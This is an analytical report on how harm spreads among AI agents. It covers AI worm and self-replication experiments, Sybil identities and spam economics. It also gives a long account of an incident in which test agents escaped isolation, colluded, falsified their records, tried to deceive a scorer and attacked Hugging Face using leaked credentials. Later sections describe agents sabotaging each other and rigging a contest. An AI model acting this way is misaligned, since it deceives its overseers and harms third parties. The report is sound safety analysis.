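In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network included Linux and Windows computers and internet-connected devices, with the kinds of weaknesses common in companies. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm reached about 60% of the machines.

The worm used an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each target. Patching a single flaw was enough to protect a machine from Code Red, but it would not reliably stop this worm, which could try another attack. The worm also ran its model on the machines it had compromised, so further infections used none of the attacker's own computing power, and no AI company could refuse its requests.

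Here too, the researchers chose the weaknesses, though they partly answered that objection by using ones that real companies often leave unrepaired. An isolated test network still cannot show how often those weaknesses occur together, or how quickly staff would respond to a machine that suddenly began running a language model. The worm also needed some machines powerful enough to run the model. It used others only to reach further targets, so it reached more machines than it ran copies on.

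The worm spread slowly compared with earlier worms. If it started on one machine, it doubled about every day and a half on average to reach 20 in a week, though growth was probably faster at first, while easy targets remained. Slammer, which fitted into a single 404-byte packet, doubled every 8.5 seconds. A 4-gigabyte model is about ten million times larger than that packet. A worm that carries a model spreads more slowly, but it can deal with machines its creator never anticipated.

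### Fifteen TV boxes

Starting from the need for powerful hardware, Zhou and Freeman asked in Anthropic's post of 12 October 2026 whether a model could replicate across cheap household devices. In the first experiment, described in Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), each box ran two of the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation that text passes through.

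The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour. An agent that needed 100,000 tokens to find and set up a new host would take about three days, which fits the doubling time of "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect for such a replicator.

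People divided and installed the model in this experiment, so it shows only that the hardware can run it. Another test examined whether a small model could do the installing. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to get an 8-billion-parameter Llama model working on nine types of hardware, including a Mac and a PC with a gaming graphics card, and it succeeded on eight. Ordinary malware tends to fail at installation on unfamiliar devices, because its author has to prepare for each type in advance.

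Success at this set-up task also rose when models left notes for later copies. Nolan reports a success rate of 45% for the first generation and up to 84% for later ones. This is the closest thing to experimental support for part of the evolution argument, because it shows useful changes passing from one generation to the next. It does not show selection, because different lines of copies did not compete.

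A model that fits on a single cheap device is much less capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model was given three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One informal trial proves little about small models in general, but it illustrates why Anthropic spread a larger model over 15 boxes.

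### Eight simulated devices and the dispute over them

For the main replication test, Anthropic's researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. They placed a worm on one and instructed it to install a working model on the others. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

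Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiment showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that Anthropic's testing software had launched the agents, the researchers had told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer called the set-up "engineered to succeed". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* made similar criticisms, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post more favourably, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

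Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the strict sense. GLM-5.2 was too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. It installed an 8-billion-parameter model that had not shown it could continue the copying. Turning off GLM-5.2's server would have ended the spread. The post warns that a replicator would have no central point to shut down, but this warning concerns a future version that runs entirely on the devices, so the test does not directly support it.

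The objection about hacking also describes the test accurately. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. But such poorly protected devices are common. 量子位 cites Kimwolf, a conventional botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. Kimwolf shows that attackers can break into many such devices, though not that a language model could do so on its own.

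The agents were following instructions, so the test doesn't show whether a model would start to spread by itself. That objection doesn't apply to a worm released on purpose, because an attacker would give the model the same instruction.

Anthropic's researchers had conceded several of these points in the original post. They disclosed the separate server and described the result as an upper bound on real-world success because the open port required no login. Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The remaining disagreement is about the headline claim that small models may be only months away. That claim rests on the researchers' rough estimate that, if models of up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their past rate, one would match GLM-5.2 on the copying task by the end of 2026.

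A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to direct the copying while running on the infected devices, and no published experiment has had a model do both. A 26-billion-parameter model needed 15 boxes on one local network, and most homes have only a few such devices. Splitting the model across several homes would probably make it even slower, because it would have to send intermediate results over the internet for every token.

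Even a very large outbreak would have little computing power. 量子位 reports an estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run 133,000 copies of the model, one for every 15 devices, and produce 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second per copy, the total would be nearer 52,000, or about 26 processors. Anyone who only wanted that much computing power could rent it. The advantage of using two million TV boxes would be that their owners are unlikely to notice a problem and their manufacturers seldom issue security updates. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, people would have to clean about a fifth of them each day to stop the growth.

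## Can errors and bad conduct spread without an attacker?

Errors and bad conduct can spread among AI agents even when no outsider intends harm. In July 2026, about 1,200 test agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and worked together to cheat on their tests. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had planted an instruction telling them to do so.

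Agents can repeat a false claim until it seems well supported, copy what their peers do, or recruit one another to a shared aim. All three happened in the July incident. Experiments on smaller groups give more mixed results, and in some, agents reduced each other's mistakes.

### When repetition looks like confirmation

If an agent wrongly reports that a bus runs on public holidays and two other agents repeat the claim, a fourth can find three sources that agree. If the three were independent and each was right 80% of the time, their agreement would make the claim more than 98% likely to be true, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand. If two had only copied the first, the claim would still be only 80% likely.

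*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an invented claim spreads among language models. The claim enters the contexts of neighbouring agents, which mistake it for supporting evidence and repeat it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents may also save such a claim in shared memory and reason from it later. The error can therefore return long after the original conversation.

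*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines a group as having reached "false consensus" when adoption of such an error across the group passes a chosen threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds. This excludes confusion that the group soon clears up.

Errors don't always grow as agents pass them on. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports 500 runs on questions from ten fields, in which agents running on three different models refined each other's answers in turn. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell by about a third, from 0.422 to 0.272, although separate measures of factual consistency and quality also fell slightly at each step. The result may depend on the task, because an agent that has to improve an answer has a reason to question it, while an agent that picks up a fact from a forum for some other purpose may not.

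Groups of agents do much worse when the right answer depends on something only one member knows. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two investments, then voted on which to choose. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one.

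Across 400 runs per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other Claude models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These groups could fail without any agent saying anything false. Studies of people find the same pattern, in which group members never mention what only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree.

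Anthropic also tested the opposite weakness, trusting a bad source. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 kept getting about 85% of its decisions right, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A source that was repeatedly wrong by accident could mislead an agent in much the same way.

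Making agents more sceptical of every source would help with the liar but hurt the groups of four, where the others needed to believe a lone dissenter. Agents have to judge which sources to trust on which points, and in an open network they often know little about those sources.

### Copying, or just thinking alike?

Agents often behave alike without having influenced one another, so a bad habit can appear in many agents that share a model at once without spreading between them. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment and asked them to build a game, 18 each created a separate working version of the code and gave it the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and many of them wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests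 and accepted 117.

A pricing experiment gives better evidence of influence. Three to eight agents sold the same goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The other sellers' prices are enough to guide an agent in such a market, even if no one proposes collusion.

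Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. To show that a habit has spread, researchers need to see an agent encounter it in another agent and then adopt it. The records of the Hugging Face incident contain several such cases.

### How one request for help became a message board

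OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Some agents had enough computing budget to run for days. OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate, but agents used weaknesses in a shared store of software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. They also looked for ways to deceive the scorer and alter their own records.

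Two accounts of what followed appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and written reasoning.

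Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents used the same package store, so it left a short note there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours the number of agents had reached 76.

At first, the number of participants doubled about every half hour, but over the next three hours the doubling time lengthened to nearly six hours. One likely reason is that agents found the board by looking through the store themselves, and those inclined to look there soon had. Participation spread more from this shared source than from agent to agent, so a reproduction number describes the board's growth poorly. Many more agents arrived when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents, still a small minority of all those running,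 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Some agents had started a less popular board about five hours before PHASEONE10841's, and agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the package store after an outage, which happened to erase the messages, but agents were communicating through it again within days. OpenAI believes the models acquired this behaviour from training in which some agents were allowed to work together, so deleting the messages could not remove it.

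### Roles, rules and a shared mistake

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the second agent became the main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

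Agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. They used words such as "hold", "veto" and "owner" to stop one agent from undoing another's work. In one case, a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The responsible agent later returned and thanked the one that had replaced it. The rules sometimes failed. One agent invited vetoes on a risky step but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead.

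The records show how one of these conventions spread. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent independently created one, which held 12 entries by 11 July. Later on 10 July, an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox, noted that having one would make messages easier to find, and made its own within minutes. Wijk and colleagues call this the earliest clear case of copying they found, because the earlier mailboxes may have been separate inventions.

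Ready-made tools spread more widely than ideas alone. At least three agents seem to have worked out how to falsify parts of their own activity records before the technique became popular. It caught on after another agent posted a package with working code, and about 7% of the agents studied eventually used some version of it. The earlier agents apparently shared no such package, which may be why nobody followed them. However, the reconstructed times are too uncertain to establish the order of events.

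The agents did much of this work because of a mistaken belief. Within hours, they had found a way to calculate the hidden data without breaking into anything. But because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the data and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the answer and received full marks. Instead, agents warned each other about the check and spent days trying to defeat it.

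The same group corrected other errors. When some agents' virtual computers restarted unexpectedly, one early theory blamed a lack of memory, but it lost support after others reported restarts without any shortage. A later prediction of when the next restart would come also failed, and agents quickly said so. They could probably correct these errors because they could watch for restarts and compare notes. In contrast, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and never learned its score. Errors that agents get no feedback on can survive in a large group even if its members are willing to change their minds.

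### How reluctant agents joined in

The attack on Hugging Face began as another attempt to learn about the scorer. On 10 July an agent discovered that some Hugging Face credentials were openly available online and still worked, and it shared them with the other agents. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read private data from the company's servers. After a second agent confirmed the method and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing.

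Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% of the 533 then active, though some may have taken part only briefly. To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as acting on an assignment or agreed division of work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers did not check these labels closely, but the gap between the first and the other two is large. Most agents seem to have joined because they already wanted what the attack might provide and the board gave them a way to pursue it.

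Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, then gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it. No outsider was involved, but the agent mistook a peer's message for a legitimate order, a weakness similar to the one that prompt injection exploits.

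Agents also persuaded each other to sacrifice their own tasks. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and ask them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. One agent agreed, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had already lost its score by seeing the answer illegitimately, and that the results could save hundreds of others. The agent appears to have run the experiment.

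The recruiter's argument relied on the mistaken belief about the scorer. An agent that had seen the answer had lost nothing, because it could still have submitted it and passed. The false claim made agents easier to recruit, and their experiments then helped search for a check that did not exist.

### Those that refused

A few agents declined. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another held back from restarting or deleting the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

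Peer influence sometimes encouraged restraint. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a compromised system to ask for access. It was unsure whether this would be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed. Deference to peers had helped spread the attack, but here it let a single objection stop a harmful step.

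No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 agents' records found three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and some agents raised concerns on the board instead.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and investigators could not establish why. The 11 agents they ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by then, and activity fell sharply. Losing the coordinators may have contributed, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that we cannot tell whether removing the coordinators alone would have been enough. The attack had also produced little useful information about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. A later group still found the old board and adopted its method of signing messages, so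 that method outlasted many of the agents that had created it.

### How far the incident applies to open networks

The agents were much more alike than agents belonging to strangers would be. About 95% ran the same research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had closely related problems. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A school's agent and a hotel's agent would rarely have such a strong shared interest in a scheme. But they wouldn't need to discover a hidden channel, because an open network already lets them communicate.

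OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its public products use. In a later test with ExploitGym, the standard ChatGPT software and instructions made a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in everyday use would behave this way, but it does show how quickly bad conduct can become normal once many agents share a goal and a place to talk.

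Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction of events is fairly complete, but their interpretation is less certain. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose records they held, but they had only six days at OpenAI, and many of the records were millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and it made errors that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and was one of the two models that had taken part. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts of the agents' motives or how well they cooperated.

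### Agents that sabotage each other

Conflict can also spread from one agent to another. After seeing similar behaviour in real use, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each agent started with no information about the others. Only one version could be in use, so each agent's progress undid the work of the other two. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours at a time.

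With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work. When one agent tried to finish its task, the other two mistook this for an attack, and their response gave the first agent a real reason to retaliate.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. In the runs that ended in a truce, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, left apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. Some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability did not always mean a more peaceful start.

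In several runs, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by agreeing to hold a speed contest and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour it. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, so a truce between agents does not show that they are still serving their users.

The experiment shows that retaliation can begin without a malicious participant. Anthropic had given the agents instructions that could not all be satisfied, and agents with different owners will probably sometimes receive conflicting instructions too. Because the experiment involved only three agents at a time, it does not show how far a conflict would spread through a larger network.

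### What can Moltbook posts tell us?

A 2026 AAAI/ACM study examined more than 500 posts on Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, that proposed private languages for agents. Adopting such a language would make it harder for people to follow what the agents were doing. The posts seemed to show shared aims developing in public, but showing that a language spread would require evidence that other agents learned it and used it in later messages.

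It is also unclear how many of these proposals came from agents acting on their own. People wrote or steered many of the Moltbook posts that went viral. An owner can tell an agent what to post, or ask it for something dramatic and let it choose the words. Language models are also trained on a lot of fiction about machines that conspire, so similar posts from many agents may reflect that training more than influence between the agents.

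Posts written by humans can still be harmful, because agents may read them and act on them. Spread is about how agents react to a post, not who wrote it, and evidence about those reactions is limited. The test of posting times by Zerhoudi and colleagues, described earlier, found no sign that mentions of risky abilities were spreading.

The Hugging Face investigators could trace an agent's steps from the message it read to the reasoning it wrote and the action it took, but Moltbook's public record contains only posts. A reply that agrees with a proposal may come from an agent that has changed its behaviour, one that is merely being agreeable, or a person using the agent's account.

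## How do spam and fake identities exploit free entry?

When joining a network takes almost no money or effort, one party can join a thousand times and outvote everyone else. Easy entry also makes spam profitable even when nearly every recipient ignores it. Both problems are older than AI agents, but agents can make fake identities more convincing and let one sender hold many conversations at once.

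### Why one party can pose as many

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, distinguished between entities, the actual people or machines, and identities, the names they present to others. A member that meets strangers only through messages sees identities and has to work out how many entities are behind them. It can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests or the word of other members. Douceur showed that without a trusted agency, both a member's own tests and the word of others fail in any large network.

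A member can test newcomers by giving each one a task that uses up a machine's resources, such as solving a hard puzzle or storing a large amount of random data. The task must be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so a party with 50 times that member's resources can pass under 50 names. The tests must also happen at the same time, or one machine can pass, free its resources and repeat the test under any number of other names. A storage test can continue after entry, because the member can keep asking for pieces of the data, but it then takes up most of every newcomer's disk.

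Vouching has a similar flaw. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest member can get several identities accepted if members test newcomers at different times. It can pass three members' tests under one name, then three other members' tests under another, and so on. With 100 honest members, it can get 33 names accepted this way.

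These methods work only if all members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all newcomers at once, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that only certification by a trusted agency could eliminate false identities, but notes that Douceur did not explain how the agency would ensure that each entity gets only one identity. An open network will not necessarily fill with fakes, since an attacker also needs a reason to create them. An entry test can still make fakes harder to create.

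### 100 honest agents and one owner of 1,000

Suppose a network has 100 honest agents with separate owners, and another owner adds 1,000. That owner now has 91% of the votes and wins even if every honest agent votes the other way.

Checks that rely on agreement among most peers also fail. If an agent asks five random members, there is a more than 99% chance that most are fake and a 62% chance that all five are. Asking more peers makes a fake majority even more likely. The benefit of majority voting that Niu and colleagues calculated, described earlier, depends on the voters being separate agents that make their own judgements.

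Ratings are just as easy to distort. If 100 honest agents rate a bad service 20 out of 100 and 1,000 fakes rate it 100, the average is 93. Using the median helps only while fakes are in the minority. The median would stay at 20 with 50 fakes, when the average would be 47, but it rises to 100 with 1,000 fakes.

An entry test that limited this owner to 50 identities would leave it with a third of the votes, enough to decide a close question but not to overrule honest agents that agree. False identities give no advantage over agents that ignore how many members recommend something, such as those that test a program themselves or deal only with partners their owners know.

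### Polluted files in KaZaA

In the early 2000s, record companies exploited free entry to the file-sharing network KaZaA. They worked with firms such as Overpeer, which added large numbers of damaged copies of new songs, often with a long burst of noise in the middle. Users downloaded these copies into their shared folders, and other people then downloaded them from there.

Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2005), in *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, searched most of the file-sharing network for copies of seven recent hit songs. Between 19% and 77% of each song's copies were polluted, and the share was more than half for four of the songs. Of five older songs, three had less than 2% polluted copies, which suggests that most of the pollution of new songs was deliberate.

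KaZaA let users rate files, but fewer than 2% of copies had a rating, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the polluters rated their own files highly. For the most polluted song, 52% of well-rated copies were damaged. Ratings were still somewhat informative, since for every song, well-rated copies were less likely to be damaged than copies overall. But the polluters seem to have added new versions faster than users could rate the old ones.

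Someone who plays a damaged song will usually notice and can delete it, but a malicious skill may work as advertised, so agents that use it have less reason to stop sharing it.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

At the end of January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Nothing limited how fast one person could register agents, so a few owners could account for most of them.

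By 6 June, the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (7%) were "human-verified". That label presumably means a person had claimed the agent through an X account. It does not mean that each agent has a different owner, and X accounts are easy to create. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 31% of the owners' X accounts had no followers. Some of the unverified agents may be fake and others dormant.

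Far fewer agents actually posted. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents over the site's first nine days and found that 13.7% showed signs of shared control, such as numbered names, matching hours of activity or identical posts. The largest operation used 136 names to make 2,411 identical posts about creating a cryptocurrency token. A careful owner can avoid these signs by varying names and timing, and unrelated agents may appear linked because they run on the same schedule.

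Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the early period. Their comments were more varied than those of a typical account, so a filter for repeated text would probably have missed them. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site went offline and reset its access keys, but on 5 February a new account posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

### Why write access mattered

The database exposed private information, including email addresses and agents' access keys. Attackers could also change it, which undermined trust in everything on the site. They could have rewritten a post after other agents had approved it, or used a stolen key to post as an agent with a good reputation. Thousands of agents might then have read a hostile instruction under a name they had reason to trust.

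Wiz confirmed the danger by editing a live post. Moltbook's first repair blocked access to the keys, but outsiders could still edit posts for more than an hour afterwards. Wiz reports no malicious edits, but says the flaw puts the posts, votes and reputation scores from that period in doubt. Resetting the keys prevented further impersonation but did not help identify which earlier posts were genuine.

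The vote counts were doubtful for other reasons too. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in Zhang and colleagues' dataset. Most of these votes were probably fake, especially since one agent had publicly described a flaw in the voting system. Zhang and colleagues instead treat such scores as evidence that the site's ranking system rewards hostile posts.

### A test to prove that a poster is an AI

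Moltbook initially had no way to check that a poster was an AI. In February it added a lobster-themed maths problem in scrambled text, which a language model can solve within the time limit but a person usually can't. People got around it with a script that sent the problem to a language model, and could then post whatever they liked.

The test shows that a model solved the puzzle, but not that an agent chose the words of the post. A harder puzzle would not help, because people can use the same models that agents do. The test also does not prevent Sybil identities, because each of an owner's 1,000 agents can pass it.

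### Fake reviewers in agent registries

ERC-8004, a standard introduced in January 2026, provides public registries on blockchains where agents can list their services and receive ratings. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register an agent or rate one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
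|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid entry that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Typical cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of ratings from suspected Sybil reviewers | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 16% | 78% | 87% |

Only about 7% of all the registrations had a valid entry that listed a service. Many of the rest were empty placeholders. The 98,702 usable descriptions included only 14,530 different texts. However, bulk registration is not always deceptive. One platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

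The registries forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. To detect this, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers with a common source. Shared funding does not prove shared control, since unrelated people may receive their first coins from the same service. But reviewers in the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent judgement.

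Changing a reputation cost very little. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of extra ratings of 100 it needs to reach a target average t is

n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which would cost less than three cents on Base. The typical agent needed only one more. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid or used the agent. Requiring proof of payment would offer limited protection, because an owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet and lose only the fees.

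### Why spam pays when almost nobody buys

Sybil identities help an attacker distort a count, while a spammer needs only a few people to respond. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how few people respond by infiltrating Storm, the peer-to-peer botnet described earlier. They changed the links in some of the spam it was already sending to point to harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

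Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send about 348 million of the altered emails advertising an online pharmacy, and mail servers accepted roughly 83 million. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the copied site and 28 attempts to buy, about one for every 12 million emails the machines tried to send. The attempted purchases were worth $2,731.88 in total.

The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 a day while it was active. If it had run without a break, it would have brought in about $3.5 million a year. About half would probably have gone to the pharmacy. Spam pays if

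response rate × profit per sale > cost per message

The Storm botnet's spam emails earned about $8 per million before the pharmacy's share. Hiring someone to send them would have cost nearly $80 per million, so the campaign could have made money only if sending was almost free. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that the botnet's operators were using other people's computers to advertise for themselves. The researchers warn against applying their response rates to other campaigns.

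### What changes when agents send the messages

A language model can write a different message for each recipient and answer any replies, but using one costs money. Suppose a tailored message costs a hundredth of a cent and each sale earns $50. The sender then needs one sale per 500,000 messages to cover that cost, about 25 times Storm's rate. Whether tailoring improves responses that much depends on the product and the audience.

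Spammers with stolen access avoid this cost, much as the Storm botnet ran on its victims' computers. Wiz found that some agents on Moltbook had sent each other working credentials for OpenAI's models in private messages. Anyone who read Moltbook's exposed database could have used the models at the account holders' expense.

Automatic replies also reduce the work needed to run longer frauds. A person can keep up only a limited number of conversations with potential victims, while one owner could have agents conduct thousands and step in only when a victim is about to send money. If a recipient ignores one identity, the owner can use another to try a different story or pose as a satisfied customer.

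Agents may give spam more attention than people do. Fewer than one in 7,000 of the delivered pharmacy emails led to a visit, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that 90% of posts on Moltbook received a first reply within a minute. Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents came through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, so an account with no reputation could still find an audience. But a reply is much easier to get than a payment, and some of the replies were themselves spam. Reading unwanted messages also costs the agent's owner money, even if the agent rejects them all.

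An agent with a wallet can pay without asking a person, which removes the hesitation that stops many scams. So far, most of these wallets contain little to steal. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the typical agent had received $0.70 in total.

There is little sound evidence that agents run token scams on their own. The repeated token messages on Moltbook were spam, but they do not show that anyone lost money. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that several cryptocurrency transactions mentioned on the site took place well before the posts appeared, so the posts could not have caused them. The closest case is the malicious skill that Unit 42 found pooling agents' money, but a human operator stood to profit from it.

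### Who pays for an entry check?

Free entry enables both fake identities and spam, so the obvious response is to make joining or posting harder or more expensive. Each way of doing this also burdens some honest members.

| Requirement | Whom it mainly deters | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit or fee | Senders who earn very little per message | Owners with little money, and agents without a wallet |
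| Proof of work (solving a puzzle by computation) | Attackers with little computing power | Agents on phones and old computers |
| Proof of personhood (showing that each owner is a different human) | One person posing as many | People who cannot or will not take the check, and agents without an owner |
| Verified owner (linking each agent to a known person or company) | People who fear being traced | Owners who need anonymity or lack accepted documents |

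Fees work best against bulk spam. A fee of a hundredth of a cent per message would have cost Storm's operators $100 for every million emails, which earned them about $8. An honest agent sending 100 messages a day would pay one cent a day. The same fee would hardly affect a fraud that earns $5,000 per million messages. A refundable deposit deters spammers who expect to lose it when someone reports them, but it costs an owner little if their fake voters go undetected.

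In the ERC-8004 registries, rating an agent cost about 20 times as much on Ethereum as on Base, and a much smaller share of Ethereum's ratings looked false. But Ethereum also had only about 1,800 ratings that weren't suspicious, compared with roughly 9,000 on Base, so the higher fee may have discouraged honest reviewers too. The blockchains also differ in their users and software, so the fee may not explain either difference. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the cost of influencing a score should rise with the amount of money that depends on it.

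Proof of work favours whoever has the most computing power. If the puzzle for each identity takes a laptop an hour, a server 50 times as fast can create 1,000 identities in 20 hours. Someone who controls a botnet can use the infected computers to solve the puzzles. Making the puzzle harder slows the attacker down but also excludes more of the honest members who have weak machines.

Proof of personhood is the most direct way to deal with false identities, but it has to verify owners, since an agent can have any number of copies. If each person had one vote regardless of how many agents they ran, someone running 1,000 agents in a network with 100 other people would have one vote out of 101. Douceur noted that ways to establish people's identities online generally depend on some contact in the physical world. That makes them slow and intrusive, and people can still sell or lend their identities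 after being verified.

Unlike the other requirements, verifying owners also makes it possible to hold someone responsible for what an agent does. But a person or company can legitimately own many agents, so the network must still limit the combined influence of each owner's agents. Someone must also decide which documents or accounts are acceptable. That authority can refuse applicants, so a network that depends on it is no longer fully permissionless.

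## What can contain a spread that no one controls?

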